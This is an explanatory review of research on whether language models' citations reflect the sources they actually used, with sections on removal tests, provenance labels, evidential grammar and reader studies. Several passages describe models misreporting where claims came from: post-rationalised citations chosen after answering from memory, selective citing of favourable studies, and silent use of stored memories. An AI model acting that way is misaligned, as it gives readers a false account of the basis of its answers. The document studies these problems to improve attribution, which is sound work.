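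The test can also make the opposite error and pass a model whose citation was post-rationalised. A model could answer from memory, then choose a citation by carefully comparing the meaning of each passage with its answer, ignoring the planted words. The test therefore measures how a model chooses its citations, and gives only indirect evidence of where it gets its answers. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the added text leaves the rest of the model's process unchanged, and that checking this would require looking inside the model.

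A model that moves its citation could also be following its instructions. The prompt told it to use only the numbered passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain some of the answer's words. Khan and Bhuyan raise this objection and say that checking a sample of cases by hand would show how often it applies, but they have not done this. The objection seems strongest when the altered passage is about the right subject, because a few added words might then be enough to make it support the answer. For 186 of the 499 NQ questions, all five passages came from a single article, so a reader who followed a moved citation would still reach the right article.

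Models don't rely on matching words alone, because the altered passage's subject also affects whether they cite it. After text was planted in the passages, Command R+ cited relevant ones almost five times as often as random ones. The difference was smaller for Qwen, at 14.8% against 7.6% on HAGRID.

Which pages a model cites can also depend on factors unrelated to support. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) recorded GPT-5.4's web searches, kept the results fixed except for small changes, and had the model write its final answer again. They studied 113 pairs of pages, with both pages in each pair supporting the same fact. When one page appeared as structured text with headings and lists instead of continuous prose, it gained an average of half a citation per answer. The total number of citations did not rise, and the competing page lost almost none. The two versions also differed somewhat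 in wording, so layout may not be the only cause.

Selvam and Ghosh then ran identical inputs twice and found that 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed by chance. Khan and Bhuyan avoided this by always taking the most probable token, but commercial systems usually have some randomness. On such a system, the planting test first requires measuring how often citations change when nothing is planted. Adding four unrelated words to the passage would be another useful control, because it would test whether any change to the passage makes the model more likely to cite it.

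### Removing the source

A more direct way to test causal effect is to remove a source and see how much less probable the statement becomes. *The Deterministic Horizon* expresses this as a score for a document *d* and a claim *c*:

score = P(*c* | *d* present) − P(*c* | *d* removed)

Suppose a model has the burial register and gives a probability of 0.9 to the words "3 March" after "Anne Holt was buried on". Without the register it can only guess the date, so the probability falls almost to zero and the score is about 0.9. For the claim that Berlin is the capital of Germany, removing the document probably changes very little.

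Removing one source at a time takes a separate run for every source, and it misses sources that give the same information. If two entries give the date of the burial, the model can still get it from one when the other is removed, so neither appears to matter.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random combinations instead. They split the context into sentences, delete a different random selection in each run, and record the probability of the original statement each time. Let *v*ᵢ be 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it isn't, and let *p* be the probability of the statement. They then fit this formula to the results:

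log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

The left side stretches probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, over the whole number line, so that a sum can predict them. Each weight *w*ᵢ estimates how much sentence *i* contributed. A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting method pushes most weights to zero, and fewer runs are needed. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to find the two important sentences among 98.

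Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the weights by removing the sentences that scored highest. On Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, this lowered the probability of the statement more than removing the sentences that other methods picked. One of those methods used attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. It came close to ContextCite on Llama but did poorly on Phi-3. Later work reduces the computation needed. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of removing each source in turn, partly by using a smaller model to narrow down the candidates. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents a method that learns to predict this effect using attention.

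The weights identify the text that influenced a statement, even if that text doesn't support it, which makes them useful for finding errors. If a model misreads a sentence, a search for support may find nothing, while ContextCite can point to the misread sentence. In a test, Llama 3 8B judged the accuracy of its own answers better when given only the sentences with the highest weights than when given the whole context.

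Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, work at the level of single words with a method called MIRAGE. At each step of the answer, they compare the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the retrieved documents. The size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*m* = Σ P(*w* | documents) × log [P(*w* | documents) / P(*w* | no documents)]

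where the sum covers every possible next token *w*. If the documents make no difference, *m* is 0. MIRAGE selects the tokens with high values. For each one, it finds the token that the model would have preferred without the documents. It then uses gradients, which estimate how a small change in each input token would alter the output, to find the parts of the documents that favoured the actual token over the alternative. The documents that contain those parts become the citations.

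On short answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human annotators 83.4% of the time without tuning and 86.7% after tuning on 142 labelled examples. An entailment checker with machine translation reached 84.2%. But the annotators judged whether each document supported the answer, not whether the model had used it. The agreement therefore shows that the documents MIRAGE identifies as influential usually support the answer, but doesn't confirm that they influenced it. The removal test in *ContextCite* is better evidence of influence.

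### What removal tests miss

Removal tests work poorly when the model also has the fact in memory. Even if a model takes "Berlin" from the document, it would still answer "Berlin" without it, so removing the document hardly changes the probability of that answer and the document seems unused. The test shows whether the model needed the source, which is a stricter standard than whether it used the source. Wallat and colleagues allow for this in their definition of faithful citation. If the relevant part of a source changes, a model that cites faithfully should either change its statement or reach the same statement by other means, such as its memory.

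Replacing a fact in the source can reveal more than deleting it. To find out whether a summary includes a given fact, *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) changes that fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" of primary schools to "two thirds", and measures how much less probable the same summary becomes. The same method could test a citation. Suppose the document named Munich as the capital. If the model still wrote "Berlin", the answer would presumably come from memory, whereas "Munich" must have come from the document. This doesn't settle the original case, because a model may behave differently when its source and its memory conflict than when they agree.

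Earlier sentences in an answer can also hide a source's effect on later ones, because ContextCite and MIRAGE both hold the preceding text fixed when they test a statement. If the first sentence gives the date of the burial and the fifth repeats it, removing the register may barely affect the fifth, since the model can copy the date from the first.

Removal tests can also link a source to a detail that the model invented in response to it. If the register were missing, the model would be unlikely to write about Anne Holt at all, so removing the register would make the invented sentence "She left three children" less probable.

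Despite these problems, removal tests should be most reliable for the sources that matter most here, which are obscure documents the model has no memory of. If a statement gives a detail from such a document, and removing the document makes that detail improbable, the detail very likely came from the document.

### Does the model hold a record of where a fact came from?

A model that labels its own statements would need some information, as it writes, about whether the content comes from its input or its training data. Yu, Xing and colleagues (*The Attribution Blind Spot*, 2026) looked for a related signal in nine versions of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. They ran each model with and without a Wikipedia passage in its input and compared the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the differences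 whether the passage had been in the model's training data.

Accuracy here is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen passage from the training data than to one from outside it. Guessing would score 0.5. The classifier reached 0.71 to 0.95, depending on the model, while methods that rely only on how probable the passage's own text is to the model reached 0.55 to 0.60. Those methods don't compare runs with and without the passage, so the comparison isn't equal. The logit lens, an older technique for reading internal states, averaged 0.86, slightly above the new method's 0.84. Both results suggest that internal states contain information that the text's probability doesn't.

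The main caveat is that the classifier detects whether a model saw a passage in training, not whether it answered from that memory. The model may still have taken its answer from the copy in its input. Yu and colleagues say their method can't tell whether any single answer came from the source or from memory. They suggest experiments that force a model to use one or the other, which would provide the missing ground truth.

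There is also some doubt that the method detects exposure. The "seen" passages date from before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018. But Llama 3.1 has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, so it may have trained on many of the passages labelled unseen. The classifier could partly be separating older articles from newer ones. Yu and colleagues got similar results with passages on similar topics, but that doesn't remove the difference in dates. On another benchmark, MIMIR, the method did no better than chance, which they attribute to the way MIMIR divides its texts.

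Asking a model where something came from is simpler. Reality monitoring is psychologists' term for a person's ability to tell what they perceived from what they imagined. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a test of this ability for six open models. In some trials, the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second. In others, it received one word and had to supply the second itself. It then had to say whether the second word had been given to it or was its own.

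When asked straight away, the models identified their own words correctly every time, which was easy because the incomplete pair was still close by in the conversation. In a second experiment, the questions came after a series of pairs. Without feedback, the models correctly identified 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own, an average of 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most models, though not Llama 3.3 70B, were biased towards answering "external" and could hardly tell the two kinds of words apart.

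A model with a similar bias would credit its own additions to its sources when writing a report. However, the experiment used single words and fairly small models, and Ranjan and colleagues note that they did not test retrieved documents. They also left the context window at the software's default length, so the earliest pairs in the longer series may not have fitted into the input, leaving the models without the information they needed. Still, the results suggest that a model should record where each statement came from as it writes, because it may not be able to tell afterwards.

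### How a small model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, traced the decision to cite inside Llama 3.1 8B. They asked simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and ran each one twice, with a document that contained the answer and with an irrelevant document. The prompt told the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

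They then used activation patching, which here copies a component's internal values from the relevant run into the irrelevant one. If this makes the model start a citation, the component contributes to citing. Its score is the share of the difference between the two runs that the copied values recover.

The decision to cite depended on many components and relied heavily on matching names. An early layer processes the word "Uganda" in the document, and that information then reaches the word "Uganda" in the question. Changing the internal values at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or prevent a citation. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive, although one would expect a strong effect there if the citation depended on the model having read the answer in the document.

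This fits the planting results, in which a few matching words could lead the model to cite a document. But name matching was an unusually good strategy in this experiment, since the irrelevant documents were apparently about other subjects. The experiment doesn't show what the model would do with a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. Van Dort and Heuss also studied only one small model, mainly with single documents, and did not trace how it produces the answer, so they can't say how far answering and citing share the same components.

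Strengthening the relevant components by a factor of 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations on the simple questions. On questions that need several documents, the same change raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

### When the input has no boundaries

A model can't reliably keep sources apart if its input doesn't show where one ends and the next begins. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tests a common case in which a user pastes some text, asks for an edit, and types a casual comment underneath. In one example, the user added "I barely slept last night" below a technical question, and DeepSeek V4 Pro worked the comment into the edited question as "After a sleepless night, I can't decide whether this approach is justified".

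With the comment on the next line, 20 models included it in the edited text in 7.7 to 66.7% of 300 cases. A blank line did not significantly help any of them. Markers around the pasted text significantly reduced the errors in 19 models, and an instruction to leave out anything outside the markers nearly eliminated them in most. The results for the three most capable models were:

| Model | Comment on next line | Pasted text inside markers | Markers and instruction |
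|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

When the comment suited the pasted text, such as a code comment below some code, the rates for these three models rose to between 56% and 65%. The models seem to use subject and style as clues to where text came from. Some of these cases are ambiguous, and a human editor who received the same plain text could make the same mistake.

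Retrieval systems usually number their passages, so the boundaries between passages start out clearer than those in a pasted message. The boundaries can disappear later, such as when an agent combines several pages and its own reasoning into one set of notes. Keeping the boundaries marked in those notes would be an easy precaution, although the experiment doesn't test it.

### When correctness is enough

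Someone who only wants to verify a claim can reasonably ignore most of this. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that the sources that support a statement don't depend on which model wrote it. If the reader finds on the cited page that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it doesn't matter how the model arrived at "Berlin". People also write from memory and look up a reference afterwards, and few would call the footnote dishonest if the reference supports the text.

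Post-rationalisation, where a model recalls a fact and then finds a page that agrees, can provide more evidence than copying the fact from a page. The reader then has two sources, the model's memory and the page, though they aren't independent if the model learned the fact from that page in training.

Correctness is enough when the reader opens the source, can understand it, and needs nothing else to accept the claim. This is true of most dates, figures and quotations. The argument for relying on correctness alone is weaker in other situations.

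Correct citations can still mislead when the sources disagree. Suppose a system retrieves five studies of a drug, two favourable and three unfavourable. A model already biased towards the drug could cite only the two favourable studies, and every citation would be correct. A reader who checked those two would learn nothing about the other three. To test for this, an evaluator could change the unfavourable findings to favourable ones and run the question again. If the conclusion stayed the same, the model had probably given those studies little weight.

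Whether the model used its source also matters when the source can change. A company assistant may cite the current leave policy but answer from an older version it saw in training. The citation is correct as long as the two versions agree, but when the policy changes, the answer may not change with it. *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes that a compliance assistant's decision should count as properly based on a paragraph only if removing the paragraph would change the decision. That seems too strict, because a second paragraph might justify the same decision. Replacing the paragraph with a different rule would be a fair test.

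To correct an error, developers also need to know what influenced the model. If it misread a page, they can improve how it handles that page, but if it relied on outdated memory, better pages may not help. Publishers care too, because citations bring them credit and visitors. When two pages support the same fact, citing either would be correct, so correctness can't determine which one deserves the citation.

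For law and medicine, where documents can be too complex for users to check, Wallat and colleagues also argue for evidence that the model used the cited document. Such evidence would help less than it seems, because a model can use a document and misunderstand it. The user would still need someone to judge whether the document supports the claim.

The label "Supported by this page" is accurate whenever the citation is correct, but "Taken from this page" is accurate only if the page also influenced the model. The model's own citation is weak evidence that it did.

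## How should a model show that it has gone beyond the source?

A citation points the reader to support for a statement, but it doesn't show which statements lack support. Those statements need a provenance label, which shows how a statement relates to its source, for example as a quotation, an inference or an addition from memory. Before designing the label, a developer has to decide which additions the model may make and which of them it must mark.

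### Three policies

The simplest policy is for the model to write only what the source supports and decline the rest. Its main advantage is that the model doesn't have to determine whether a fact came from the source or from its training, which the models that Ranjan and colleagues tested often got wrong. The model only has to compare each statement with the source, and anyone else who has the source can repeat the comparison. Tao and colleagues found that models can follow this policy fairly well when instructed to.

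If a model may include only what the source supports, readers lose additions they need, and the supported text can mislead them on its own. For example, a burial register dates Anne Holt's burial to "3 March 1742" but contains nothing about calendars, so the model couldn't warn readers that she was buried in 1743 by modern reckoning.

Another policy is to add freely but mark every addition. The model can then explain the calendar, mention the 1538 order to keep registers and suggest that the widow was poor. If every addition is marked, the reader can also infer that the unmarked text is in the source.

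That guarantee is fragile. Suppose a page has 30 additions and the model has a 95% chance of recognising each one, independently of the others. It will mark all 30 only about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21), so roughly four pages in five will have at least one addition that looks as if it came from the source. A sparse source also means more marks. In Tao and colleagues' test with ten source sentences, nearly half of the output would have needed them.

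The third policy is to mark only the additions that matter to the reader's decision. Readers have limited time, and they can realistically check three marks on a page. But the model has to guess what the decision is. A family historian needs the warning about the year and may not care whether Anne Holt was poor, while a historian of poverty may care more about the fee. Unmarked text also becomes ambiguous, since it could come from the source or be an addition that the model classed as minor. And an outsider can't easily show that a model broke the policy, because the policy depends on a guess about the reader.

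Combining these methods seems better than using any one alone. The model could label the important additions in the text and keep a full list for anyone who asks. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, recommends something similar for the side effects of a model's actions (OpenAI, 2025). When the details are extensive, the model should summarise the main points and offer "a more detailed audit trail upon request". A full list of additions would not clutter the page, but it would still depend on the model recognising them.

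### Medicine, history and fiction

For a summary of a patient's medical record, the source-only policy is the safest. A doctor may act on any line of the summary without having time to check the record, and a plausible guess could end up in the record as a diagnosis. When information such as a diagnosis is missing from the record, the model should say so instead of leaving it out. I would make one exception, for safety warnings. If the record lists two drugs that interact dangerously but doesn't mention the interaction, the model should add a warning under a separate heading.

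A historical reconstruction needs a mark on every addition. One register entry can't provide a life story, so the additions are the reason for writing the piece. Readers will want to dispute them, and later writers may build on them. If a model invents three children for Anne Holt and leaves them unmarked, someone could add them to a family tree, and others could copy them from there.

Fiction needs very few marks, because readers expect invention. OpenAI's 2025 Spec applies this reasoning to a user who asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article, where inventing them isn't lying because the user can't reasonably expect them to be true. However, the sample answer attributes an unemployment rate of 2.3% to the Ministry of Finance, and anyone who saw that sentence outside the article could take it for a real statistic. A novel about Anne Holt could include a short afterword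 listing what comes from the register. Marking the facts, instead of the inventions as usual, is less work when most of the text is invented.

### Why "probably" isn't a provenance label

Models often write "probably" or "it seems" when they are unsure. These hedges can look like provenance labels, but how certain a statement is and where it came from vary independently. If the ink in the burial register had run over the fee, all four combinations could occur:

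| | The model is sure | The model is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **In the register** | "She was buried on 3 March." | "The fee was probably two shillings." |
| **Not in the register** | "Parishes had been ordered to keep registers since 1538." | "She was probably poor." |

A reader who relied only on the hedges would group the fee with the claim about poverty, and the burial date with the 1538 order. But the reader can check the fee by looking at the page again, while checking the claim about poverty requires evidence about burial fees in general. The 1538 order has no hedge, so it looks like part of the register.

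Linguists distinguish evidentiality, which concerns the source of information, from epistemic stance, which concerns the speaker's certainty (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026, *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*). "According to the World Factbook", "my brother believes" and "I've heard that" indicate a source, "definitely" and "might" indicate certainty, and a single sentence can indicate both.

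The researchers put false claims, such as London being the capital of France, into these forms and tested whether 18 fairly small language models accepted them. Appeals to authority were among the more persuasive forms, while reports of someone's belief and expressions of weak certainty were among the less persuasive. Naming a source can therefore make a claim more or less convincing depending on the source, so a scale of certainty can't capture where a claim comes from.

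### The same two sentences in six forms

A model using a parish burial register as its source might write, "Anne Holt, a poor widow, was buried on 3 March 1742. Parishes had been ordered to keep registers since 1538." The register doesn't support the word "poor" or any of the second sentence, but it supports the rest. The model could mark these additions in at least six ways. In the table, bold type stands for colour.

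| Form | Result |
|---|---|
| Wording | The register records that Anne Holt, a widow, was buried on 3 March 1742, and I infer from the fee that she was poor. I know from elsewhere that parishes had been ordered to keep registers since 1538. |
| Inline tags | Anne Holt, a poor [inferred from fee] widow, was buried on 3 March 1742. Parishes had been ordered to keep registers since 1538 [memory]. |
| Footnotes | Anne Holt, a poor† widow, was buried on 3 March 1742. Parishes had been ordered to keep registers since 1538.‡ <br>† Inferred from the fee. <br>‡ From the model's memory. |
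| Colour | Anne Holt, a **poor** widow, was buried on 3 March 1742. **Parishes had been ordered to keep registers since 1538.** |
| Brackets | Anne Holt, a [poor] widow, was buried on 3 March 1742. [Parishes had been ordered to keep registers since 1538.] |
| Separate section | *From the register:* Anne Holt, a widow, was buried on 3 March 1742. <br>*Not in the register:* The fee suggests that she was poor. Parishes had been ordered to keep registers since 1538. |

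Labeling an inference in the wording of the sentence survives copying best, because anyone who copies the sentence also copies the label. The wording can also include the reason for the inference. But it takes 38 words here instead of 20, and its precision depends on the choice of verb. "The register implies that she was poor" would be too strong, because the conclusion also needs an assumption about what burials usually cost.

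Inline tags can mark a single word as an addition and show what type it is, and they remain when someone copies the text. But they interrupt the prose, so a page with many tags is tiring to read. Brackets are shorter and just as portable, but they don't distinguish what the model inferred from what it remembered. Readers may also mistake "[poor]" for an editor's clarification.

Footnotes leave room for an explanation, but they are easy to skip, and someone who copies only the sentence will leave the note behind. Readers are also used to footnotes that point to evidence, so they could take a footnote mark on an unsupported claim as a sign that the claim has a source.

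Colour is the quickest to read and can mark individual words, but it disappears when someone pastes the text into a plain text box, and some colour-blind readers may miss it. Readers also need to know what the colour means. In 2023, Google gave its Bard chatbot a button that coloured statements according to whether a web search found similar content. The colours did not show where Bard had got the statements.

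A separate section is easy to read and clearly divides the source from the additions. Moving "poor" out of the first sentence also makes the model state it as a claim. But a reader who copies one paragraph can lose the heading that labels it, and the model can put material in the wrong section.

Software can combine several forms of marking. Sarkar and colleagues mock up an interface that marks quotation, paraphrase, deduction and induction differently. They also describe existing systems that do part of this. InkSync highlights text that appears to contain new information and prompts the user to verify it, and Traceable Texts links phrases in a summary to the matching phrases in the source. Such marks help on screen, but they survive copying only if the software writes them into the text.

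In ordinary answers, I would flag the few important additions in words. A dense reconstruction needs tags, because flagging every addition in words would make it far too long.

### Languages that mark the source of information

People faced this problem long before language models. In *Evidentiality* (2004), the linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald estimates that about a quarter of the world's languages have grammar that requires speakers to indicate how they know what they are saying. Speakers of Tariana, a language of the north-west Amazon, choose among five verb endings, depending on whether they saw an event, perceived it through another sense, inferred it from visible traces, assumed it from general knowledge or heard about it from someone else.

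Turkish has a simpler contrast in the past tense. *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü*, "Ahmet saw Ali", traditionally suggests that the speaker witnessed the event, while *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş* suggests that the speaker inferred it or heard about it (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026, *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*). Linguists write the two verb endings as *-DI* and *-mIş*, with capitals for sounds that change from word to word.

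These systems have two advantages over footnotes. The mark is only a syllable or so long, and speakers can't easily forget it because the verb needs an ending. But the Turkish categories don't fit a model's needs very well. A model witnesses nothing, so under the traditional rule it would use *-mIş* both for the burial date in the register and for its own inference that Anne Holt was poor. Tariana would at least mark the report and the inference differently.

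Speakers evidently use the Turkish endings to show how far they trust information as well as where it came from. Karakaş and Şimşek asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences that began with phrases such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water" or "According to the lady next door, the water". The information always came from someone else, so under the traditional rule speakers should have used *-mIş* throughout. Among answers with one of the two endings, however, *-mIş* made up 32% when the source was trustworthy and 48% when it wasn't.

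This shows how a marker of where information came from can also come to signal how confident the speaker is in it. The speakers weren't necessarily misusing their grammar, since "according to" had already identified the source and some linguists regard *-DI* as a plain past tense instead of a sign of direct experience.

Ten language models did not reliably follow the human pattern. Gemma 3 27B used *-DI* in 98.5% of its usable answers for trusted sources and 88.9% for less trusted ones, shifting in the same direction as the speakers did. Orbita shifted in the opposite direction, from 67.5% to 81.5%. Most of the others showed no reliable difference or gave too few usable answers. These are small or medium-sized open models, and newer systems may do better, but a Turkish reader can't rely on the verb endings in such a model's output to show where information came from.

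Evidential grammar also relies on speakers knowing how they learned something. People usually know this, at least for recent events. Aikhenvald points out that a speaker can lie about the source of a true statement, and a model could misstate the source by mistake.

### The Leiden brackets

Editors of ancient inscriptions and papyri often must fill gaps in a damaged text. In 1931, scholars meeting in Leiden agreed on a common set of signs to show what an editor has done. Square brackets enclose lost letters that the editor has restored. Round brackets enclose the editor's expansion of an abbreviation, and a dot under a letter means that the surviving traces are ambiguous. Other signs mark letters that the editor has added or removed to correct the ancient writer's mistakes.

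If damp had destroyed part of the burial entry, an editor could print it as "Mar(ch) 3. Buried Anne H[olt], wid[ow]." The signs show exactly which letters the editor added, and they distinguish expanded abbreviations, in round brackets, from restored text, in square brackets. Most of the signs are ordinary characters, so they survive copying well. A reader can remove everything inside the brackets to see what remains on the page. Software could apply the same test to a model's output by deleting the marked additions and checking whether the source supports the rest.

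But the brackets don't show how reliable a restoration is. The restored text may be a formula that occurs in hundreds of inscriptions, or it may be a guess at a name. Later writers can also ignore the brackets and build arguments on such guesses, which the ancient historian Ernst Badian warned against in his 1989 article "History from 'Square Brackets'".

The system also assumes an editor who is transcribing a particular text and knows which letters were added. A model that paraphrases a source writes new sentences, so its output has no direct equivalent of surviving letters. The method suits quotations and close transcriptions better than free retellings.

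### How intelligence analysts separate reports from judgments

Intelligence analysts face a problem closer to a model's, because they write new prose from incomplete sources for people who have to act on it. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, sets the standards for US intelligence analysis. Under one of its rules, analysts must distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. They must also state an assumption explicitly when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap, and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

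An analyst could write about the burial register: "The entry records a fee of two shillings. We judge that Anne Holt was probably poor. This assumes that two shillings was a low fee. If every burial cost that much, the judgment has no basis." This is longer than a tag, but readers can see what to dispute.

The directive also treats certainty separately from origin. It defines "probably" as a likelihood of 55 to 80%. It distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgment, which depends on things such as the quality of the sources, and it bars analysts from expressing both in the same sentence. OpenAI's 2025 Spec instead recommends expressing uncertainty in conversational phrases such as "I think" and avoiding percentages unless the user or developer asks for them.

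This convention suits a research report best of the human conventions discussed here. It requires writers to clearly separate information from judgment throughout, but to explain only the assumptions that matter. However, it relies on a trained analyst who can identify those assumptions and on colleagues who review the analyst's work. A model can learn to write "we judge" in the right places without the phrase reflecting how it arrived at the statement.

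### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI's 2025 Spec comes close to the policy of marking only what matters. Under the Spec, a model should express uncertainty when doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and take more care when the stakes are high. The suggested phrases include "If my sources are correct". In one example, the model looks up Paraguay's population and names the website and the United Nations data behind the figure. Giving an older figure without searching counts as a violation.

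This rule concerns uncertainty, though, so it would not by itself require a model to label a fact it remembers confidently, such as the 1538 order. OpenAI's ranking of outcomes could even discourage labels if developers treated them as hedges. From best to worst, the ranking is a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Adding "This is from memory" needn't make an answer less confident, so developers who train with such a ranking should score origin and certainty separately.

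OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec several times. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the October edition, which groups the guidance under five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

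Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The new edition adds guidance on how a model should use past conversations and stored memories about the user. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should work this information in "silently or naturally" when possible. This makes conversation smoother, but it can leave the user unaware that part of an answer rests on something they said months ago.

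These documents describe what OpenAI wants, but the company acknowledges that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, under which Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has and be open about its reasoning. It should also avoid creating false impressions, including through technically true statements or selective emphasis. These standards apply to sincere statements, not to fiction or role play.

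The rule against false impressions seems to me a better basis for provenance labels than the rule about calibration. If Claude puts a fact from memory among cited sentences, the reader may conclude that the cited source contains it. That impression is false even if the fact is true and Claude's confidence in it is justified. But a model would have to infer this from a general principle, so a developer who wants consistent labels will need to give a more specific instruction.

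### What citation features leave unmarked

Anthropic's Citations feature, released for developers in January 2025, addresses part of the problem in software. The developer supplies documents, which the system divides into sentences or other small units. Claude's answer comes back in blocks of text, and each cited block includes pointers to the passages that are supposed to support it. The software copies these passages directly from the documents, so Claude can't invent them. OpenAI's web search tool similarly returns the address of each cited page and the position of the citation in the answer.

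A pointer shows where to look, but not whether the answer quotes the passage, paraphrases it or infers something from it. A pointer can also be correct even when the answer adds a word, such as "poor", without marking it as an addition. TROVE's links between sentences have the same limitation.

A block without a citation is also ambiguous, since it could be an inference, a fact from memory, an invention or just a linking phrase such as "Here is what the register contains". Colouring all uncited text as a warning would mark harmless phrases and miss additions inside cited blocks. The citations are stored as data alongside the text, so they are lost when a user copies the text unless the application writes them into the answer.

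GenProve labels each pointer, for example as a quotation or an inference, and doing the same would fix part of this problem. The feature would also need a label for additions with no passage to point to, so that developers can show readers which statements lack support.

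## Do readers notice the marks and use them well?

A mark is useful only if it leads readers to accept more of the correct claims, reject more of the wrong ones, and spend their checking time where it is needed. A mark that only makes readers more suspicious fails this test, because they will also reject correct claims. Provenance labels are harder to use than warnings because they show where a claim came from, not whether it is correct. A claim labeled "inferred" may still be correct, so a reader who rejects every inference is misusing the label.

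Most experiments test simpler aids, such as showing readers a source or flagging a suspected error.

### Full documents, passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. The researchers had prompted the model for plausible errors, so about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article as a PDF, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer's wording, and another saw a model's explanation of the answer.

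| | Full PDF | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The last two rows follow from the published averages if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong in every group. Let *A* be the share of answers people accepted, *R* the share they judged correctly and *w* the share that were wrong. Then

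share of wrong answers accepted = ½ + (*A* − *R*) / 2*w*

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they differed greatly in how many errors they caught. People with the explanation missed more than half of the errors and were just as confident as the others. Their acceptance rate was 1.34 standard deviations above that of the PDF group, a very large effect. People with the passages caught the most errors but also rejected more correct answers, so they caught more errors partly because they were more suspicious overall.

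Overall accuracy would be even more misleading if errors were rarer. If only 10% of the answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, the explanation group would still miss most of the errors but would have the highest accuracy, at 92%, compared with 89% for the PDF group and 84% for the passages group.

However, the comparison put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had prompted that model to justify the answer. The model sometimes objected anyway. One that really checked the answers might have helped more. Irons and colleagues also excluded responses from people who had mostly not opened the aid, so the study shows how well people use each aid but not whether they would look at it.

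### Do readers open the evidence?

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to assess, each with an AI system's verdict and two evidence documents. Half of the verdicts were wrong. The documents were on the same page, hidden in boxes that opened with a click. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

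Readers are much less likely to follow links to other websites. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with an AI system's help. Half of the AI answers came with three links, but 189 of the participants never clicked one. The contrast suggests developers should put the evidence next to the claim, but the tasks also differed. Warren and colleagues asked people to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, which probably encouraged them to check.

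Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the study can't show how much the evidence contributed to these results. Explanations partly replaced the evidence. In the group without a real explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdict.

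Readers who open a document can still misjudge it. Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

Kim and colleagues varied whether the AI's answer came with sources, an explanation, both or neither. The table shows how often people's final answers matched the AI's.

| What people saw | AI was right | AI was wrong |
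|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources alone made people agree with the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while an explanation alone made them agree more in both cases. Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

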